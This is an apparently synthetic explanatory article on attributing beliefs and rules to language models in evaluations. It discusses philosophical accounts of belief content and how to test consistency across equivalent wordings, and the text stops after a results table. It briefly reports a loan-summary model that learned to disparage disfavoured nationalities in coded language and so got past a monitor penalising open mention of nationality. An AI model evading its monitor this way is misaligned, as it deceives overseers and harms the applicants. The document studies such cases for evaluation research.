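# How finely to attribute beliefs and learned rules to language models in evaluations

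## What an evaluator claims when saying that a model believes something

In AI evaluation, an attribution is a claim that a language model believes or knows something, or follows a rule. Evaluators use attributions to explain what a model has done or to predict what it will do next. Attributions differ in grain, which is how finely they distinguish between contents or between underlying processes. A coarse attribution treats more of these as the same than a fine one does.

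A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how probable each possible next token is, and picks one. It repeats this step to produce a whole answer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, first on a huge body of text and then on further examples that turn the text predictor into an assistant. To evaluate the model, an evaluator writes prompts, scores the responses and draws conclusions about what the model can do or tends to do.

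Several of the behaviours that safety evaluators worry about are defined partly by what the model believes, although evaluators could in principle describe only its responses. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) names deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming. Lying is the clearest case, since a false sentence is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test of lying on this condition. It defines a lie as a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$, where the model intends the receiver to take $S$ as true. Inaccuracy is a separate failing in which $B$ itself is false, so a model that faithfully reports a false belief is inaccurate but honest.

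Ren and colleagues therefore have to measure $B$. They put the proposition to the model three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record "no belief", and nothing the model then says under pressure counts as a lie. This rule is already a choice about how finely to attribute beliefs, and it affects the score. Adding more rephrasings can only move cases into the "no belief" category, so the count of lies would stay the same or fall even if no model became more honest.

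In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) justify the word "belief" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point about raccoons that, whatever we call the animal's internal state, we still predict its behaviour by reasoning as we would from beliefs. By "belief" they mean only a state that carries information and is separate from any motive. They avoid "knowledge" because the traditional account of it adds truth and justification. Some researchers define belief using a probability threshold. For example, *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), a study of how people explain what others think, reads "the player believes $p$" as "the player gives $p$ a probability above some threshold", and "knows" as the same thing with $p$ true. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour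 makes sense as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. An evaluator can therefore test predictions based on a model's quasi-beliefs without settling whether it really has beliefs.

Claims about learned rules raise the same difficulty. A rule specifies what to do in which circumstances. Safety researchers say "the model has learned not to do that" about as often as they say "the model knows that".

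### The ticket rule

Take a constructed example. A company lets a language model run commands on its servers. Staff send it requests, and some of the requests come with an approved ticket, a record showing that somebody with authority has signed off the change. The model's instructions contain a rule, in one of two wordings:

- Run the command only if the request has an approved ticket.
- If the request has no approved ticket, do not run the command.

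A request either has an approved ticket or doesn't, and the model either runs the command or doesn't, which makes four combinations. The two wordings are logically equivalent because both forbid running the command without a ticket and allow the other three combinations. Neither requires the model to run the command when the request has a ticket. "If the request has an approved ticket, run the command" does require that, so it is a different rule, and it is easy to use in a test by mistake.

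Suppose the model obeys the first wording, but under the second it sometimes runs commands that have no ticket. It may have the rule but have trouble with the two negatives in the second sentence, in which case the company can keep using the first wording. Or it may never have had a rule about tickets. The word "only" may have made it generally cautious, and then its good record under the first wording is weak evidence of how it will handle next month's requests, some of which will be urgent or come from a senior manager. A third possibility is that the model has learned to comply with one sentence but not the other, so it has one of two rules that a logician would count as the same rule.

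The record of passes and failures is the same on all three readings. What the evaluator should write depends on how finely they attribute beliefs, a choice people often make without noticing.

### Content, process and subject

The first choice is which formulations to count as the same belief or rule. A formulation is the wording or format in which someone puts a proposition or rule to the model. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a long line of studies that credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in one blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __". A model that answers Berlin may still answer Hamburg when given "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". Such a model knows the capital of Germany by the one-blank standard, but not by a standard that requires a correct answer to every paraphrase.

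The strictest notion of belief that Fierro and colleagues formalise requires the model to believe everything that follows from $p$ and nothing that contradicts it. No human meets this standard either. Philosophers dispute even the weaker principle that anyone who believes a proposition also believes everything logically equivalent to it (closure under equivalence).

An evaluator also chooses whether the claim covers only the model's behaviour or also the mechanism that produces it. Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions, assuming it is rational. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) contrast it with representationalism, using the example of a model that brings up a personal detail the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. An interpretationist may credit the model with a belief on that evidence. A representationalist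 will also want to find an internal representation with the right content that helps produce the later answer. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as two aspects of the question and investigate both. David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes a "thought log" that lists a system's beliefs and other attitudes over time. Recording the mechanisms responsible for them would extend the log.

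The behavioural claim goes beyond the observed data, because "The model acts as if it followed the ticket rule" also covers requests that nobody has tried yet. It doesn't specify how the model produces that behaviour. One model might store the two wordings separately, while another might store the first and derive the second when needed. The two models could behave identically now but differently after being retrained on one wording, because the change would probably carry over to the other wording only in the second model. Some philosophers also recognise tacit knowledge, an intermediate case between a rule written out inside the system and no rule at all, in which the rule isn't written out but a real causal structure corresponds to it.

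Some safety claims depend mostly on the process behind a model's behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide something, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain people without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question. An evaluator who says that the model deceives its monitor is claiming that it worked out how to hide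 something, and the summaries alone don't support that claim.

The claim also depends on what "the model" refers to. It can mean the trained weights, which serve millions of conversations at once, the weights at work in a single conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance, or a persona, the character that the model takes on. Chalmers prefers the thread of memory that holds a conversation together, even if the provider switches models halfway. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance but consider two persona-based views serious rivals, partly because training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it adopt a broadly malicious character in unrelated contexts. The behavior an evaluator wants to predict may therefore depend more on the character than on the conversation.

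What an evaluator means by "believes" affects the results of an evaluation. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini, a Google model, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. They thought it was not just stubbornly obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They interpreted this as the prompt having changed what the model believed. If they are right, the Gemini in that conversation was wrong but not lying when it said "I am Qwen", whatever beliefs one attributes to the weights.

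Their other case comes from the MASK benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing an agent who guards a secret facility under the White House, assured the President that every document was safe and described its own upright posture as it spoke. The character is certainly lying to the President, but it is much less clear that the model is lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues told the model in such scenarios that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to being Gemini.

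Attributing the ticket rule to "the model" also requires saying what "the model" refers to. If the rule appears only in the instructions, at most the model in that conversation has it, and a new conversation without those instructions starts without it. "The model has learned the rule" suggests something about the weights that tests with the rule in the prompt cannot show.

### Four ways for formulations to be the same

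Evaluators routinely say that two prompts "ask the same thing". They can mean at least four different things by it.

Two sentences are paraphrases if they express the same meaning in different words. Hase and colleagues give the example of "A viper is a vertebrate" and "Vipers are vertebrates." But people have to judge whether the meaning is the same, and datasets apply this standard loosely. One pair listed as paraphrases is "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" A retired player may coach a team he doesn't play for, so a model could correctly give different answers to these questions.

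Two sentences are logically equivalent when logic alone guarantees that they are both true or both false, as with "if it is a viper, it is a vertebrate" and "if it is not a vertebrate, it is not a viper". Likewise, logic guarantees that an action complies with both wordings of the ticket rule or with neither. Equivalent sentences can look very different, and recognizing the equivalence can be hard, so a model that misses it may be failing at inference rather than missing a belief. Entailment is weaker and runs in only one direction. From "a viper is a vertebrate" one can conclude that a viper has a brain, but only with some knowledge of biology, and the reverse inference fails because an octopus has a brain but no spine.

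Mathematical equivalence requires calculation, and often a premise about the agent as well. Smolin and Wilder wrote decision prompts in matched sets of three. In one of their settings the model has to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, without knowing whether the patient has it. One prompt tells the model to act if the probability of disease exceeds a stated threshold. Another offers a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The third makes a missed case $r$ times as costly as a false alarm. Write $p$ for the probability of disease. The bet has a positive expected value when

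$$rp - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Under the third prompt, the expected loss is $1-p$ from acting and $rp$ from not acting, which gives the same threshold. With $r = 2$, all three prompts amount to "act if the probability is above one third", but only for a risk-neutral agent that maximises expected value. Smolin and Wilder allow that a risk-averse agent might turn down the bet and still follow the plain threshold without having contradictory beliefs.

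Finally, two formulations may agree only on the cases tested. Suppose that in the company's trial every request with a ticket happens to contain the word "approved", and no other request does. Then "run the command only if the request contains the word 'approved'" matches the ticket rule in every trial. But the two rules would give different results for a request without a ticket that says "my manager hasn't approved this yet, but please go ahead". The same problem arises in refusal training. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason about a harmful request or have just learned a trigger that stands in for one.

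Confusing these relations leads to two opposite kinds of error. An evaluator who treats the bet and the threshold as paraphrases will call a risk-averse model incoherent. One who treats the two ticket wordings as paraphrases may report that the model ignores its instructions when it is in fact mishandling negation. The opposite error seems worse for safety. Five hundred correct refusals on the trial requests fit both the ticket rule and the rule about the word "approved". If the two rules later give different verdicts and the model departs from the ticket rule, the evaluator named the wrong rule and the model has not contradicted itself.

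Anyone who reports that a model believes something or has learned a rule, including the company, needs to know how far the claim can justifiably extend beyond the answers that support it. That means knowing which other wordings the claim can cover, what mechanism it can imply, and whether it can apply to the weights, the conversation or the persona.

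## Should logically equivalent formulations count as one belief?

How far good results under one wording of the ticket rule carry over to the other depends partly on what the content of a belief is. Philosophers have developed several accounts of belief content with people in mind. On the coarsest account, the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways that things could be. To believe that a request has a ticket is to rule out every world in which it doesn't. Logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same belief, and anyone who believes one also believes the other (closure under equivalence).

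### Why equivalent sentences might express one belief

The main argument for this account is that beliefs explain action, and most actions don't depend on wording. Robert Stalnaker, who defended the account in 1984, held that to believe $p$ is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if $p$ were true. Hoek (2022) makes this precise in *Questions in Action* by giving each of an agent's options a value in each possible world. Someone who believes $p$ never takes an option $b$ if another option $a$ is better than $b$ in every world where $p$ is true. This principle is stated in terms of worlds and outcomes, so the wording of $p$ makes no difference. A human administrator who has learned the ticket rule will turn away a request without a ticket whether she read the rule in the first wording, the second or a Portuguese translation. Her colleagues can predict this without knowing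 which version she read.

The cost appears in three steps. Suppose that $\varphi$ entails $\psi$ and that an agent believes $\varphi$.

1. $\varphi$ is logically equivalent to "$\varphi$ and $\psi$". Whenever $\varphi$ is true, $\psi$ is true as well, and so is the conjunction. Whenever the conjunction is true, $\varphi$ is true because it is one of the parts.
2. By closure under equivalence, the agent believes "$\varphi$ and $\psi$".
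3. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts, so the agent believes $\psi$.

The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of each of its beliefs. Every logical truth follows from any belief, so an agent with even one belief believes all logical truths, however long their proofs. This is the problem of logical omniscience, which Jaakko Hintikka discussed in 1975. If a single set of worlds represents all the agent's beliefs together, the agent also believes whatever follows from several of them combined. Hoek points out that nobody with such beliefs would need a calculator or find a Rubik's cube hard.

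Giving up step 3 is unattractive because, as Elga and Rayo (2021) note in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, nobody who understands "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. That leaves giving up closure under equivalence, but Hoek shows that this achieves little unless the link between belief and action changes too. If $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, then $\psi$ is true in every world where $\varphi$ is true. An option that is better in every world where $\psi$ is true is therefore better in every world where $\varphi$ is true, so an agent who acts on $\varphi$ will act just as if it believed $\psi$.

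Hoek takes an example from an experiment in which students at the University of Arizona estimated yearly numbers of murders. One group's median estimate for Detroit was 200, while another group's median for all of Michigan, which contains Detroit, was 100. Hoek imagines a student who guesses about 150 for Michigan and then, when Detroit comes up, recalls that Detroit alone had over 200. Even if she had no belief about the Michigan total, the classical principle wrongly predicts that she won't guess 150, because her belief about Detroit already makes 150 a worse guess than 300.

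### Contents structured like sentences

A finer account builds contents out of parts, as grammar builds sentences. The two wordings of the ticket rule can then have different contents, so the derivation fails at step 2. Elga and Rayo show why this is attractive with a story in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby, and it is obviously reasonable for him to make the small effort of reading it. Standard decision theory can't explain why, because it gives every logical truth probability 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking. If probabilities attach to sentences, and equivalent sentences can have different probabilities, Watson can be unsure of the answer and has a reason to look.

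But then nothing stops him from being more confident in "it is sunny and windy" than in "it is sunny". A natural remedy is to make him respect only the obvious entailments. Whenever $A$ obviously entails $B$, his credence (degree of belief) in $B$ must be at least as high as his credence in $A$. Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work. Take a long proof from $A_1$ to $A_n$ in which every step is obvious, and write $q$ for Watson's credence. Then

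$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n).$$

So $q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$, and Watson respects the entailment from the first line of the proof to the last, even though that entailment may be far from obvious. As long as he has one credence for each sentence, any requirement that covers all the obvious entailments also covers some that aren't obvious.

Anyone who uses structured contents also has to decide when two wordings express the same belief. Elga and Rayo describe a pianist who must press a key with her left hand and could use her ring finger. A theorist could describe that option as "use second finger from left" or "use fourth finger from right". If the pianist's credences treat the two descriptions differently, the same movement can have two expected values, and it is unclear which should guide her. The same problem arises with evidence. Someone who steps outside may learn that it is "sunny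 and windy" or that it is "windy and sunny", and the two could lead her to different new beliefs. Elga and Rayo think these questions may have answers, but that the theory is incomplete without them.

If each logically equivalent wording of a rule counts as a separate belief, a rule with fifty wordings gives an evaluator fifty things that a model may or may not have learned. Success on forty-nine of them may still be a good reason to expect success on the last, but the evaluator has to justify that inference with something other than the account of content.

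### Several belief states in one agent

Fragmentation is the view that an agent can hold several belief states, each coherent in itself, and use different ones in different situations. David Lewis and Stalnaker proposed it in the early 1980s. Elga and Rayo illustrate it with a crossword entry that shows only its last two letters, M and T. Two solvers both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one fills it in. The other would write the word correctly in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt".

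Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation with a coherent probability function, and she acts on the row that fits her situation. When she is working on the puzzle, she gives the spelling of "dreamt" a high probability if she has the word in mind and a low one if she doesn't.

Within a row, all the closure principles hold. Fragmentation doesn't require beliefs to combine across rows, so an agent can believe $\varphi$ in one row and $\psi$ in another without believing "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" in any. This alone doesn't block the three-step derivation, which starts from a single belief, because a row that contains $\varphi$ also contains everything that follows from $\varphi$. Elga and Rayo therefore add that an agent can be uncertain about how sentences relate to the world, because there are possible worlds in which words like "and" don't work in the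 standard way. To be logically competent, she only needs the right information about "and", "or" and "not" as they apply to the sentences she is attending to.

They illustrate this with another of Moriarty's schemes. He offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where $S$ means that it is sunny and $W$ that it is windy:

$$((S \land \neg W) \lor S) \land (\neg(W \land S) \land ((S \land W) \lor W)).$$

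The sentence is a contradiction, because its first half is equivalent to $S$ and its second half to "$W$ and not $S$". At first Watson may give it a fair chance of being true. He then works out what one small piece is equivalent to, moves on to larger pieces, and updates every row of his table at each step. By the end every row gives the sentence probability 0, and he declines the bet without having learned anything about the weather.

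Elga and Rayo ascribe a set of beliefs and other attitudes to an agent when the behaviour that set predicts is similar enough to the behaviour the table predicts. A coarse attribution can therefore be correct even if the agent fails to act on it in some situations. They don't equate belief with a high probability in at least one row of the table, because the crossword solver would then believe both that "dreamt" has its usual spelling and that it doesn't. They also don't require a high probability in every row, because she would then not believe that the word has its usual spelling.

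Hoek objects that if the situations in the table have no systematic connection with a belief's content, nobody can tell in advance when the belief will affect what someone does. Elga and Rayo recognise that a table with very narrow rows risks becoming a mere list of dispositions. Evaluators should take this risk seriously, because they could protect any attribution from any failed test by adding a row.

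### Belief relative to a question or a topic

Hoek defines a belief as an answer to a particular question, and a question as a way of dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. In his version of the crossword case, Tom can't answer a sphinx's riddle about which English word ends in "mt", but he writes "dreamt" correctly in a letter home that night. The riddle raises the question of which words end in "mt", while writing the letter raises the question of how to spell "dreamt". "'Dreamt' ends in 'mt'" is a partial answer to both questions and is true in the same worlds either way, but Tom believes it only as an answer to the spelling question. On Hoek's principle, agents act on a belief when they face a choice that raises the question it answers.

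This account gives up closure under entailment and equivalence but keeps closure under parthood. Someone who believes that the date is 20 April therefore believes that the month is April, because the question about the month is part of the question about the date. The account also keeps a limited closure under conjunction, which combines two beliefs if the question one answers is part of the question the other answers. How many murders there are in Detroit and how many there are in Michigan are separate questions with no overlap, so the student can have a firm belief about Detroit without one about Michigan. In Seth Yalcin's earlier version of the approach, beliefs about different questions form separate compartments, whereas Hoek connects them wherever the questions overlap.

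In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) object that Hoek's account leads to very similar problems of logical omniscience and ties belief to action too rigidly. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, they criticise question-sensitive accounts more generally on similar grounds. To illustrate the omniscience problem, suppose someone believes that the number on a card is 8,051. Any answer to "Which number is on the card?" settles whether that number is prime, so the question about primes is part of the question about the number. By closure under parthood, the account implies that she believes the number isn't prime. It isn't, since 8,051 is 83 times 97, but most people would have to work that out.

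Francesco Berto and others define a belief's content by its topic as well as by the set of worlds in which it is true. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, apply this approach to ignorance, using Stalnaker's example of King William III of England. William had a view on whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let $p$ be "England can avoid war with France" and $q$ be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then $p$ is logically equivalent to "$p$, and either $q$ or not $q$", but it would be odd to credit William with a view on the longer claim.

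In their semantics, the topic of a sentence combines the topics of its simplest clauses, and words such as "not" and "and" add nothing to it. An agent is ignorant whether a claim is true if the agent does not fully grasp the claim's topic, or if the claim is true in some of the possibilities the agent leaves open and false in others. Applied to belief, this approach keeps closure under equivalence as long as the agent grasps the topics of both sentences, so step 2 of the derivation fails only when $\psi$ introduces a topic the agent does not grasp. Watson knows what sun and wind are, so on this account he would not be ignorant that Moriarty's sentence is false, even before he thought about it.

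Topics and questions don't seem to distinguish the two wordings of the ticket rule. Both wordings are about tickets and running commands, and both rule out the same one of the four combinations. If a model obeys one wording and breaks the other, someone who accepts either account will probably have to attribute the failure to something other than a missing belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts fragmentation with another explanation of limited access to information, based on how a thinker processes representations. Trouble with the two negatives in the second wording would fit that explanation.

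### When the believer is a language model

The argument from action assumes that beliefs don't have to explain wording itself. Schwarz warns in *Logical omniscience* that nobody directly observes a lack of certainty about logical truths, because "credence" is a theoretical term. People instead observe someone saying she doesn't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about her change when she has miscounted it, or making a stupid move in chess. Most observations of language models resemble the remark about pi, because the models respond to sentences with sentences. An account of their beliefs that ignores wording may therefore leave out much of the behaviour that an evaluator wants to predict. For example, someone looking for ways around a model's safety training wants to know exactly which phrasing gets a harmful request through.

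Stalnaker considered question-directed beliefs in 1991 and rejected them, partly because he wanted an account that went beyond "expert systems and people who staff information booths". A chatbot that answers factual questions is quite like an information booth, but the company's server model runs commands. It may have the rule in English, receive a request in German, look up the ticket with one tool and run the command with another. The company needs to predict whether the command runs, and the command is the same whatever language the request came in. If the model refuses requests that lack tickets, across languages and tools, a single coarse attribution explains this more simply than a separate one for each combination of language and tool.

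The case for counting logically equivalent formulations as one belief is stronger for agents with tools than for chatbots. But that case depends on the agent's behaviour being stable, and even stable behaviour could come from several habits that the model learned separately.

### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

An evaluator can also use equivalence as a standard, on the view that a model should treat equivalent sentences alike even if it doesn't. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of this kind apply to language models. Such norms apply to people, who are irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, but not to toasters. Hofweber and colleagues grant that models have internal states that represent the world, but argue that such a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that the state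 is defective whenever it is false.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a state succeeds if it improves the model's predictions of text, even if it represents something false. The training text also contains contradictions, and a model that reproduces them is doing what its developers trained it to do. Humans, by contrast, learn from a world without contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence don't generally apply to a model that has only gone through pre-training.

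They think further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, being true can become part of the function of the model's internal states, and contradictory beliefs then count as defects. They suggest that a camera, or training text that developers selected for its truth, could have the same effect. They concede that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, which may not be linked closely enough to the truth.

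For degrees of belief, they propose

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)},$$

where $as(p)$ is the probability that the model answers "Is it the case that $p$?" with some form of yes, and $ds(p)$ is the probability that it answers with some form of no. They accept that the definition doesn't work for a model that can lie. It also allows a model's credences in $p$ and in not-$p$ to add up to more or less than 1.

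Hofweber and colleagues use an argument about accuracy to show that a model's credences in $p$ and not-$p$ ought to add up to 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with true counting as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both $p$ and not-$p$. Whichever is true, its score is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. With a credence of 0.5 in each, its score would be 0.50 in either case, which is more accurate. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts are. So if a model aims at the truth, its credences should obey those laws.

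The laws of probability require equal credences in logically equivalent sentences, so this norm includes a version of closure under equivalence as an ideal, which real models may not meet. The formula assigns a credence to a proposition, but the prompt has to express that proposition in a particular sentence. If a model answers yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, the formula gives two different numbers. Someone who thinks both wordings express the same proposition then has to decide which number, if either, is the model's credence in it.

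Hofweber and colleagues also warn against treating contradictory answers as proof of irrationality. Developers have trained the same model both on contradictory text and to be truthful, so its contradictions may come from the text. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to control how consistent the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that in similar experiments, a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training data was.

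Evaluators must also decide how much coherence to demand. Watson was not unreasonable to read the note. An evaluator who marks a model down for missing a difficult equivalence is applying a standard that no human meets. But a model that doesn't infer "sunny" from "sunny and windy" fails even by everyday standards.

### What the choice commits an evaluator to testing

Suppose the company's model has passed every test with the first wording of the ticket rule. The company's account of content affects what it should expect from the second wording and what it has to vary in further tests.

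| Account of content | Expectation for the second wording | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Set of possible worlds | The model should pass, and a failure counts against the attribution | Equivalent wordings, languages and tools |
| Structured content | None that follows from the account | Every wording that the claim covers |
| Fragmentation | The model should pass if the second wording brings the same belief state into use | The situation, with the wording held fixed |
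| Answer to a question | The model should pass if the task raises the same question | The task, for example recognising a violation and avoiding one |
| Worlds plus topic | The model should pass if it grasps what tickets and commands are | Subject matter and vocabulary |

Evaluations need the widest range of tests if a model's beliefs are fragmented. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that finding out what a fragmented agent believes requires observing it carefully across contexts, since each context may bring out a different belief. They also raise the possibility that language models accept claims without believing them. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes.

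The company could therefore send the model the same ticketless request once as a routine job and once as an emergency, with the rule worded identically. If the model runs the command only in the emergency, it may be using a different belief state, or it may have accepted the rule only while the stakes were low. Changing the evidence that the rule still applies, while keeping the stakes the same, would help distinguish these explanations.

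If the company explains a failure by fragmentation, it should also say in advance which situations cause the failure. If it suspects, for instance, that the model loses track of the rule in long conversations, it can predict that the model will fail in new long conversations but succeed in them after a reminder. If the reminder makes no difference, the company has less reason to think that the model has the rule but fails to apply it.

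## Testing whether a model treats equivalent formulations alike

An evaluator can test whether the company's model has one ticket rule or several by asking about the rule in many wordings and comparing the answers. A formulation family is a set of formulations to which a system that holds one belief or follows one rule should give matching answers. Matching answers need not be identical, because "yes" to a question matches "no" to its negation.

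### Building the family

It helps to start close to the original sentence and move away gradually, because the point where the model's answers diverge is a clue to the cause. A family for the company's model could include:

1. A paraphrase, such as "Only run commands for requests that have an approved ticket."
2. A translation, such as the same sentence in Portuguese.
3. A reversal, for facts that link two things. "The approver of ticket 88 is Maria Silva" becomes "Maria Silva is the approver of ticket 88."
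4. A negated question. "Is it true that this request has an approved ticket?" becomes "Is it false that this request has an approved ticket?", and the correct answer flips.
5. The contrapositive, which swaps the two halves of a conditional and negates both. "If the command may run, the request has an approved ticket" becomes "If the request has no approved ticket, the command may not run."
6. An equivalent that takes several steps to see, such as "It must never happen that a command runs and the request's ticket is missing or unapproved." The model has to split "approved ticket" into two conditions and work out what the rule requires when either one fails.

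Smolin and Wilder's bets and thresholds lie further out still, since they are equivalent only for a risk-neutral agent.

Evaluators have to check that the formulations they group together are equivalent. Reversals are a common source of error because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, "Every command that ran had a ticket" doesn't imply that every command with a ticket ran. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions each and reviewed them by hand. Even so, their "contrapositive" of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The correct answer to both is yes, but a model that gets the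 second wrong hasn't necessarily failed at contraposition.

The test should also include similarly worded rules that are not equivalent, such as "If the request has an approved ticket, run the command." A model that treats this like the ticket rule may be responding to the shared vocabulary.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose an evaluator puts 200 claims to a model in two wordings, and the model says "true" to 180 of them under each. On 182 claims, or 91%, its two answers agree. But a model that ignored the claims and said "true" at random 90% of the time would also agree with itself often. It would say "true" twice with probability $0.9 \times 0.9$ and "false" twice with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, so its expected agreement is 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

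$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5.$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By the conventional bands in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), 0.5 is "moderate", though these bands don't establish how much agreement a belief requires. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a fixed chance rate for each test format, which is one half for yes-or-no judgments. On that scale the same 91% becomes 0.82, because a fixed rate doesn't adjust for this model's tendency to answer "true".

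For a negated question, the evaluator has to recode the answers so that "yes, it is false" counts as "false". A model that says "yes" to 90% of the plain questions and 90% of the negated ones then says "true" 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. Chance agreement is now

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

So a model that ignores the claims will answer consistently on about 82% of paraphrases and 18% of negations. Kappa is about 0 in both cases, but the raw percentages would suggest that the model handles paraphrase well and negation terribly.

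When one answer dominates, a few disagreements can change kappa greatly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale for legal summaries, where the ratings varied little and matched exactly 78.6% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing claims of which about half are true, and by reporting how often the model says "yes" to each form. Testing the identical wording twice is also useful, because a model that samples its answers can respond differently each time.

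A model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly, so a model with a stable false belief would fail their test even if its answers agreed perfectly. Someone who wants to know what the model believes should count those answers as agreeing.

### Facts learned in one order

The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each test fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but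 the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, a description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models and more data didn't help. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

This failure does not occur when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-4 readily infers "B is A" from a prompt that states "A is B", so it understands the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traces the failure to word order in training rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations, since training on both orders almost removed it.

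Current models do much better on natural facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts in both directions. Of the facts that GPT-5 was shown to have stored, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. This test is easier than Berglund and colleagues' test with invented facts, because the training text may also state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order. On Berglund and colleagues' dataset, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training on the facts) still failed completely on reversed questions, even with several attempts at each. Training the model to reason before answering recovered some of the reversals, and putting the facts in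 the prompt worked best.

If the company puts the rule in the instructions, the model should therefore have little trouble applying it in reverse. But if the company trains the rule into the weights with documents that always mention the ticket before the command, it can't assume that the model will recall the need for a ticket when it sees a proposed command.

### Negations and contrapositives in the prompt

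A model can have trouble with negation even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Gu and Chen's questions contain their own premises or concern common knowledge, such as whether cats are mammals. The table gives the percentage of questions or families that each model got right. For a single reformulation, Gu and Chen count the model as right only if it also answers the base question correctly.

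| Model | Base question | Whole family | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

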